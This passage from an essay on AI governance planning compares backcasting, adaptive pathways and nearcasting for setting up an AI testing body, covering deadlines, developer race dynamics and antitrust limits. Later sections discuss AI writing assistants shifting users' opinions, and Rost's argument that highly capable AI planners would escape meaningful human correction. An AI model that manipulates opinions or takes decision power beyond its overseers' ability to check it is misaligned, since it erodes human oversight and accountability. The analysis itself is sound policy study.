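International agreement can take even longer. Governments discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for 13 years before agreeing in November 2026 to start developing rules. Experts now have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

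We can use these cases to check the timeline in the testing body example, which allowed three years for a law and two for staffing. The EU took slightly longer than five years to get a small team with legal powers. The example also allowed two years for other states to recognise the body's decisions, which may be realistic if a few friendly governments sign separate agreements but is very optimistic if recognition needs a treaty.

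### The testing body with a deadline of 2028

Suppose a planner takes the faster forecasts seriously and wants the body to be able to stop an unsafe release by the end of 2028 instead of 2035. If she keeps every duration the same, every date in the plan moves seven years earlier.

| Step | Years | Latest start | Latest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 3 | End of 2020 | End of 2023 |
| Staffing | 2 | End of 2023 | End of 2025 |
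| Validating tests | 3 | End of 2022 | End of 2025 |
| First binding round of tests | 1 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
| Recognition by other states | 2 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |

Work on the law should have begun at the end of 2020, four months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. As of December 2026, the only step that could still start on time is recognition by other states, but the body they would recognise does not exist.

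A missed date is useful if it makes the planner ask which parts of the schedule can change. Some steps are done in sequence only because doing them at the same time is risky or expensive. Companies developing COVID-19 vaccines began manufacturing doses before the trials had finished. If a vaccine had failed, they would have thrown the doses away, but waiting would have delayed the vaccines by months.

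A government could take the same kind of risk by hiring staff and paying for validation while legislators debate the bill. Its diplomats could negotiate recognition in advance, on condition that the body completes its first round of tests. The plan would then take four years instead of eight, because the longest remaining sequence of steps is three years of legislation or validation followed by one year of binding tests. If the bill fails, the government will have hired testers with no legal powers. Other states would also have to commit before seeing the body at work.

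Even then, the body would not be ready until the end of 2030. Dropping recognition from the goal saved two years in the original plan, but it no longer helps because the negotiations now run alongside steps that take longer. Using a regulator that already has the necessary powers removes the need for legislation but saves no time by itself, because validating the tests still takes three years. To finish by the end of 2028, the planner would have to both use existing powers and cut validation to one year.

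| Version of the plan | Years | Ready if work starts now |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 8 | End of 2034 |
| Steps overlap | 4 | End of 2030 |
| Steps overlap, existing legal powers | 4 | End of 2030 |
| Steps overlap, existing legal powers, one year of validation | 2 | End of 2028 |

The fastest version would achieve less than the original goal. Its tests would be more likely to pass a dangerous model or block a harmless one. The regulator would start with whatever staff it could hire in a year, and it could act only where it has jurisdiction. The EU is a plausible place to try this because the Commission already has powers over general-purpose models, though the Commission is less independent than the body in the original goal.

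Elsewhere, a government could use interim measures that need no new law. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 without legislation, and the institute published test results for five models the following May. The institute could not block a release, but a government that buys a lot of AI could add some pressure by buying only models that outside evaluators have tested.

### Moving the deadline

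The end of 2028 stands for the arrival of a dangerous capability, so developers could also push the deadline back by slowing down. Suppose the capability is two years away at today's pace. If every leading developer halved its pace, the capability would be four years away, which would give the government just enough time for the four-year plan. By METR's estimate, halving its pace would return Anthropic to roughly its historical rate.

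This calculation assumes a steady pace, but AI that speeds up AI research would shorten the two years. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Lifland and colleagues recommend an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. That order makes sense because a company can stop training a model much faster than governments can negotiate a treaty. However, a pause is hard to verify. CFG points out that satellites can find large data centres but cannot show what developers are training inside them. A lasting slowdown therefore needs its own backcast, including inspectors and an agreement on what they may see. Some of those steps could take as long as the ones the slowdown is meant to allow time for.

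### Which steps could AI shorten?

AI shortens the deadline, but it could also speed up some of the work. It could write test cases and run them overnight, so that a smaller staff could evaluate more models. It could also draft the bill, but it could not make a coalition agree on it, hold an election sooner, or give a foreign government reasons to trust a body that government has never seen in action.

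Suppose AI makes staffing, validation and testing four times faster but leaves legislation and recognition unchanged. In the original order, the plan would take

3 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 2 = 5.75 years

instead of eight. Even if the technical steps took no time at all, it would still take five years. But in the version with overlapping steps and existing legal powers, the longest chain is three years of validation and one of testing. Both are technical, so the same speed-up would cut that chain from four years to one. AI therefore helps most where somebody already has the legal power to act.

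That assumes people can trust AI to validate tests for AI. If a model helps write the tests its successor must pass, the first model's blind spots may end up in the tests. Some validation also requires waiting to see whether models that passed go on to cause harm.

Planners have good reason to be cautious about leaving difficult questions until AI can help answer them. In an example from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Which questions can't we punt?*, there is a 50 percent chance that people and AI will later do a hundred times as much work on a question, before anyone needs the answer. Work done today would then be unnecessary half the time, so it would lose only about half its expected value.

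### Adaptive pathways

A compressed plan is still tied to one date, and the AI Futures Project's date moved by more than a year during 2026. Planners can instead decide in advance what would make them change course. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed such a method for water management in the Rhine delta and published it in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013).

Planners first set objectives and list possible measures. They then test each measure against many possible futures to find the conditions in which it would stop meeting the objectives. Haasnoot and colleagues call these conditions the measure's tipping point. Its "sell-by date" is when they occur, which may be 2040 in one future and 2080 in another. The planners then draw the measures as lines on a map like a metro map, which shows where they would have to switch from a measure that has reached its tipping point to one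 that still meets the objectives. They choose a preferred route, start the first measures, and take low-cost steps that keep the other routes open. Finally, they choose signposts to monitor and the trigger values at which they will prepare to switch.

Suppose a dyke protects a town until the sea has risen 50 centimetres, and a replacement takes 15 years to build. If the sea rises by one centimetre a year, the town has to commit to the new dyke when the rise reaches

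50 − (1 × 15) = 35 centimetres.

If the sea rises twice as fast, the trigger drops to 20 centimetres. The method suits this problem because the sea rises gradually and the rise is easy to measure with a tide gauge. Planners on the Thames use a similar approach. In 2023 they brought forward the deadline for raising defences in central London by 15 years, to 2050. They still had 27 years to do the work.

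For the testing body, part of an adaptive plan might look like this:

| Measure in force | Sign that it is no longer enough | Switch to |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | A developer refuses access or ignores a serious warning | Binding orders under existing law |
| Binding orders | Evaluators cannot finish before the planned release | A minimum notice period for every release |
| Minimum notice period | Models improve faster than evaluators can update their tests | Limits on training new models |

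The planner no longer has to know whether transformative AI will arrive in 2027 or 2050. If progress is slow, voluntary testing may be enough for years.

But exponential growth makes early triggers much harder to set. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can reliably complete software tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of work, and that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months. Both figures are illustrative. If a new measure takes a year to introduce, the length will double three times in the meantime, so the trigger has to be

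160 ÷ 2³ = 20 hours.

If the measure takes four years, the length doubles twelve times, so the trigger falls to 160 hours ÷ 2¹², or a little over two minutes. AI passed that level long ago. An adaptive plan therefore works for AI only if people can introduce the next measure quickly, which means doing the slow work beforehand. For example, legislators could pass the law now and have its strictest powers take effect only when models reach the 20-hour level.

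Signposts for AI are also harder to read than a tide gauge. The estimate that moved the November forecasts relies on information from inside Anthropic, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check whether a trigger based on this evidence has been reached.

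People may also disagree about whether a threshold has been met. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI has doubled the speed of progress, and the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed it. A legislature that ties a costly measure to such a threshold should therefore decide beforehand who will judge whether it has been met.

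AI could help with the monitoring. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, while hiring a human team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A planner could ask an AI forecaster every morning how likely each trigger is to be reached by spring. But she also needs to know what would happen if she switched measures, and researchers have not yet established how well AI answers such questions.

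Adaptive pathways lose some of backcasting's ambition. Haasnoot and colleagues still plan toward objectives, but their planners mostly respond to trends, whereas Lovins and Robinson wanted to change them. A planner who switches measures only when the present one fails may never reach a future that requires breaking with the existing system early. Switching also doesn't help if the first sign of failure is a catastrophe.

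### Nearcasting

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a different solution in *AI Strategy Nearcasting* (2022). He suggested assuming that the key events happen soon, in a world otherwise similar to today's, and asking what people should do in that world. While trying to decide which actions would make transformative AI go well, he had found that the same action could help under one theory of the future and do harm under another. For example, publicising the dangers of AI might make developers more careful, or it might make governments race to build it first.

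In a later piece in the series, Karnofsky imagined an AI company called Magma that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year using existing training methods. Magma has between six months and two years to reduce the risk before a competitor is likely to deploy something similar. With a scenario this specific, he could ask which known safety techniques Magma should try, and in what order, without first predicting the politics or technology of 2045.

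A nearcast for the testing body might assume that a developer finishes a dangerous model in September 2027 and that little else has changed since December 2026. The planner then asks who could stop the model's release. In Europe, the Commission could restrict the model if its evaluation unit learned of the danger in time. At Anthropic, METR's embedded staff could publish a warning, but the company would decide whether to release the model. These answers lead to small tasks that people can finish within months. The Commission could practise an emergency evaluation, and developers could agree on whom to call and how much notice to give. A backcast from 2035 would probably have missed these tasks, because it starts from a testing body that already has what it needs.

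Nearcasting is also easier to correct than a long-range plan. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the planner can repeat the exercise using the institutions and models that exist then.

The assumption that the world stays the same becomes weaker as change speeds up. If AI systems are doing much of the research by September 2027, the companies, the labour market and the politics around them may have changed too. A nearcast also doesn't describe a desired future. Magma could get through its dangerous year without anyone having decided how people will earn a living afterwards, or who will control the systems Magma has built.

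A nearcaster loses the most if the slower forecasters are right. She has no reason to start an eight-year plan, because the law and the treaty would arrive too late to matter in her scenario. If she repeats the exercise every year and transformative AI arrives in 2039, she will have passed over the slow steps a dozen times, even though there was time to finish them all. She can avoid this by spending part of her effort on the steps with the longest lead times, beginning with the law. That effort will be badly needed if AI arrives in 2039, though most of it will be wasted if the date turns out to be 2027.

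## Who would carry out the plan?

A plan can get every date right and still fail because the people it relies on have no reason to act. Backcasts are prone to this because people tend to write them in terms of what "we" must do. The dozen people in a workshop write "we", but the finished plan depends on governments, companies and voters, most of whom have never heard of the workshop.

The Swedish researcher Josefin Wangel examined this gap in 2011, in one of the few systematic comparisons of backcasting studies. She suggested that backcasting should include social structure and agency (the capacity of people and organisations to act) more than it does, according to *Understanding consistencies and gaps between desired forest futures*, a Swedish study that used the method. Saglietti and colleagues cite her work for the questions of "by whom and for whom" change happens.

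*Governing the transition to low-carbon futures* (2011) found a similar gap in its review of 20 scenario studies. The studies mostly analysed the effects of well-defined, uniform policy instruments, and fewer considered how institutions would have to change. A carbon tax is one such policy instrument. An analyst can start the tax on any date in a model, but in practice a finance minister has to propose it and then face an election.

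*The missing link* (2011) argues that energy futures studies are only weakly linked to policy-making partly because they neglect politics and institutions. Companies have used such studies successfully for their own strategies, which makes sense because a company can carry out its own plan.

### Naming an actor and a motive

One remedy is to ask who would take each step and why they would want to. *A participatory approach to move towards a One Health surveillance system* (Nana, Duboz and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop in Burkina Faso that handled the first question well. About a dozen officials and aid representatives planned a better system for detecting anthrax, a disease that people can catch from livestock. They worked backward from a vision ten years ahead and wrote each change on a card as "which actor needs to do what differently". For each action they then listed who would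 manage it, who would carry it out and where the money would come from.

They completed this for only one of the three parts of their vision, because time ran short and political events, including a military coup on the last day, disrupted the workshop. That part alone had 13 changes and 37 actions.

The first change on the list was a budget, which a secretariat would seek by lobbying the government and foreign donors. The plan names who would ask for the money but gives the government no reason to provide it, and participants listed a lack of political will as a barrier. "Legislators pass the AI testing law" has the same weakness until a planner says what the legislators would gain, such as credit from voters worried about AI.

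Naming a motive can also reveal a conflict. Løbner and Bang (2011), in *Sustainable Socio-technical Transition*, wrote a scenario for Södermalm, a district of Stockholm, that specifies who acts, what changes and how. In it, an imagined family, the Andersons, say that high energy prices and the savings from efficient equipment persuaded them to change their habits. They spend some of the savings on more exotic holidays. This is believable, but if they fly, they may use up much of the energy they saved at home.

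Even people with a motive to carry out a plan may not commit to it. In Almere Oosterwold, a new Dutch neighbourhood, residents must use half of their plots for growing food. The city wanted them to supply 10 percent of what Almere eats, but left distribution to them. Van der Gaast, Jansma and Wertheim-Heck (2023), in *Between ambitions and actions*, report that residents who backcast from the futures they preferred could name specific actions but had trouble committing to them. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of looking beyond one's own situation. Residents who are still waiting for a house also have little reason to promise to help distribute food. In a 2020 survey, about 15 percent of residents were still preparing their plots, 45 percent were learning to grow food, and only 40 percent had a surplus.

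### Why AI is harder than a city's energy

Løbner and Bang expect the city of Stockholm to lead in their scenario, together with others such as small, specialised companies. A city that insulates its schools lowers its own bills regardless of what other cities do.

Some energy planners have less control. Damsø and colleagues planned a renewable energy system for the Region of Zealand, which has no significant formal authority over energy. Its 17 municipalities, the utilities and state agencies would have to carry out the plan. The 2050 system would also produce a large surplus of electricity, which the planners propose to supply to the neighbouring Capital Region, so the plan depends on demand there. But a municipality that did nothing would only slow the plan down, and would not leave its neighbours worse off for having built wind turbines.

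An AI developer that waits for safety tests may well regret it if a rival doesn't. Suppose companies A and B each have a powerful new model, and the pathway requires both to wait for independent tests. The invented numbers below show how much each company values each outcome, including its share of the benefits of a safer future.

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
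| **A releases early** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Both companies prefer both waiting (6 each) to both releasing early (3 each). But if B waits, A gets 8 by releasing early and 6 by waiting. If B releases early, A gets 3 by releasing early too and 1 by waiting. A gains 2 by leaving the pathway in either case, and so does B, so both release early and get 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A backcaster can easily miss it because she starts from the outcome in which both companies waited.

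A fine could change the result. If a company gains 2 by releasing early but always pays a fine of 4, leaving the pathway brings a net loss of 2. If inspectors catch only some early releases, they must catch more than half for the expected fine to exceed the gain. The backcast therefore needs an inspector and somebody with the power to impose fines.

Repetition can help too. Each company could promise to wait as long as the other does, and to release early for good after the first breach. Let d be the chance that, after each release, the companies will face the same choice again. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if

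6/(1 − d) ≥ 8 + 3d/(1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ 0.4. The left side is the value of waiting every time, and the right side is the value of one early release followed by a permanent race. A company that thinks its next model could win the race outright will put d below 0.4 and break the promise. Cooperation is therefore hardest to sustain when the companies expect a single model to be decisive.

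The table may also be too pessimistic. A company whose untested model causes an accident could lose its customers. If that risk lowers the value of releasing early while the rival waits from 8 to 5, each company prefers to wait when it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will. Reliable information about the rival may then be enough to get both to wait. The planner should therefore ask each developer what it would do if it knew the others would wait, although a developer might not answer honestly.

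### When an agreement may be illegal

Companies that want to reassure each other have to communicate, which carries a legal risk in the United States. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

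The lawsuit does not establish that such an agreement existed. But agreements between rivals to hold back products are rightly suspect under competition law, because companies can use them to keep prices high. A court may find it hard to tell whether companies paused for safety or for profit.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks on safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

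The step "Leading developers agree to wait for tests" therefore depends on an earlier one, in which competition regulators explain what rivals may discuss. A government could instead order the wait, without an agreement among the companies. But it would then have to decide whether to hold back its own companies while another state lets its companies continue. The two governments face the same payoff table, and no authority above them can reliably impose the fine.

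### Rehearsing the moves

A group can test whether actors would stay on a pathway by having people play those actors. Kishita and colleagues list games and role-playing among the methods researchers have combined with backcasting. In Intelligence Rising, a game about AI, players act as governments and companies that are developing advanced systems. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 sessions of the game to describe how races between players made the situation less stable.

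In a game about the testing body, one team could play a developer that is running out of money and another could play a foreign government. Observers would note the first step at which a team left the pathway and what it hoped to gain. The planner could then add a fine or an inspection and run the game again.

Players in a game, however, don't risk their jobs as a real chief executive might. A game can show that the pathway needs a fine, but somebody still has to persuade a legislature to introduce one.

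### Steps that work in several futures

Planners can also look for steps that several futures share, as the CEPS group did. SCENES, a European project on the future of water, tried this in ten river basins. In *Backcasting as multi-scale governance tool*, Van Vliet and Kok explain that 15 to 20 stakeholders in each basin developed detailed stories for four very different scenarios. Small groups then each took one scenario and worked back from a desired objective for 2050. The researchers compared the groups' actions and called those that worked in all four scenarios "robust".

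Several actions were robust in more than one basin, including monitoring, education, financial incentives and better integration of laws and policies. Van Vliet and Kok conclude that such actions are likely to work in the actual future. That is reasonable, but the future may differ from all four scenarios. The actions are very general, which may be why they fit everywhere. "Financial incentives" could mean a subsidy for farmers or a charge on them, and farmers would resist only the charge.

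In *Advancing backcasting for transformative water management* (2026), Van der Voorn, Quist and Loorbach want planners to include ways to switch between pathways, as adaptive plans do, but they acknowledge that powerful incumbents limit which alternatives are available.

A step that is useful in every scenario may still hurt an actor that takes it alone. Public reporting of AI accidents would help regulators whether progress is fast or slow, but a company that reports alone may look more dangerous than its rivals. The planner therefore also needs to check whether each actor would take the step even if its rivals did not. Companies would probably protect a model's trained parameters regardless, because theft would deprive them of a valuable asset, but they may not wait months for outside tests. Steps that are useful in every scenario and that actors would take alone are a good place to start,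 but they will tend to leave out the burdensome steps that the end state depends on.

### Building part of the future now

Supporters of prefiguration would start living the way they hope to live in the future without waiting for others to adopt a plan, for example by running community gardens or giving up flying. Saglietti and colleagues suggest that backcasters could likewise help participants start making the changes themselves, at least when the system is not too broad and the time horizon is not too long.

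A group of hospitals could agree to use only AI models that an independent team has tested, and give patients and nurses a say in what the team looks for. The hospitals could do this without a new law. They would learn which tests are practical and give developers a small commercial reason to cooperate.

This answers the complaint that nobody in the workshop has to do anything. But hospitals control only what they buy, and a developer with plenty of other customers could ignore them. Advanced AI is also an extremely broad system, so it fits poorly with Saglietti and colleagues' conditions. They present their combination of the two methods as a preliminary concept for others to test.

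### When the planner's values change

So far, we have assumed that the planner always wants the same future. Over ten years she may change her mind, and backcasters often hope that participants will change theirs. Saglietti and colleagues describe "higher order learning", in which people come to see the problem itself differently. They also warn that a fixed goal may project present ideals into the future.

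AI complicates this because it may be one of the causes. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. Their texts leaned toward that side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards.

A town might decide in 2026 that a person should make every decision about welfare payments. By 2034, most residents might have relied on AI advisers for years and no longer see the point of this rule. They may have learned that AI makes fewer mistakes than officials did, or they may have picked up their opinion from advisers whose developer sells welfare software. A planner could not tell which had happened from the change in opinion alone.

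She can make the question easier to answer by recording the town's reasons along with its goal. Evidence on errors is a good reason to change the plan if residents wanted human decisions because they expected AI to make more errors, but it is irrelevant if they wanted somebody they could confront in person. The town could also ask residents who have discussed the question without AI advice. Neither step settles whether the residents of 2026 have any right to bind those of 2034.

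### When AI does the planning

AI systems can already do some of the planning. In *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (2026), AI agents work on the Dutch nitrogen crisis, a conflict between highly productive farming and environmental limits. Agents playing stakeholders draft policies, including reduction targets for each zone and payments to support the transition. Agents playing experts then assess the effects over five years. They produce two scenarios, one with low social acceptance of the policies and one with relatively high acceptance.

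This exercise works forward from 2026, but a planner could use similar agents for a backcast and compare far more pathways than a workshop can. However, an agent that plays a farmer cannot make promises for real farmers. The main thing the agents left uncertain was whether people would accept the policies, so a planner would still have to ask real people.

If AI systems become much better planners than people, officials may start to approve plans they cannot evaluate. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A legislature can let a central bank set interest rates because it can monitor the bank, judge the results and take the power back. If it delegated to a far more capable AI system, the legislature might keep the legal right to take the power back but be unable to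 tell when it should.

Rost sets six tests for giving authority to such a system: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct it, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience. A system with radically superior abilities fails four of them. Rost thinks better institutions could fix two of these failures, by limiting what the system may decide and making the arrangement more resilient. Fixing the other two would need new political theory. Citizens could not follow the reasons for decisions that bind them, and they would live under a power they could not effectively challenge, even if it always treated them well.

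The tests also tend to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the system. Suppose three checks each miss a bad plan 20 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). If all three rely on the same experts, who don't understand the plan, the figure could be as high as 20 percent.

Rost's argument is conceptual and concerns systems that do not yet exist. It also requires a system to pass every test, although Rost accepts that existing institutions do not pass them all perfectly. But AI leaders are already arguing about the question. In November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, supported keeping people in charge. According to Newsweek, Amodei distinguished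 an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, but Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is useful, but planning can shift from a task to governing without anyone deciding that it should. Calculating the latest start date for a law is a task. When the law is late, somebody has to choose between weaker tests and a later deadline, which is part of governing. If an AI system recommends an answer every week and officials always sign it, the system is in practice making the choice.

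A planner can decide in advance which choices to reserve for named people, such as changing the end state or taking an irreversible step, and can require an AI planner to predict results that people can check within months. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory that people may accept an authority because of its record, without following its reasoning, as long as they can still judge that record for themselves. Quarterly predictions would help people judge an AI planner's record, but they would provide little evidence about the parts of a plan whose results will not be visible until 2045.
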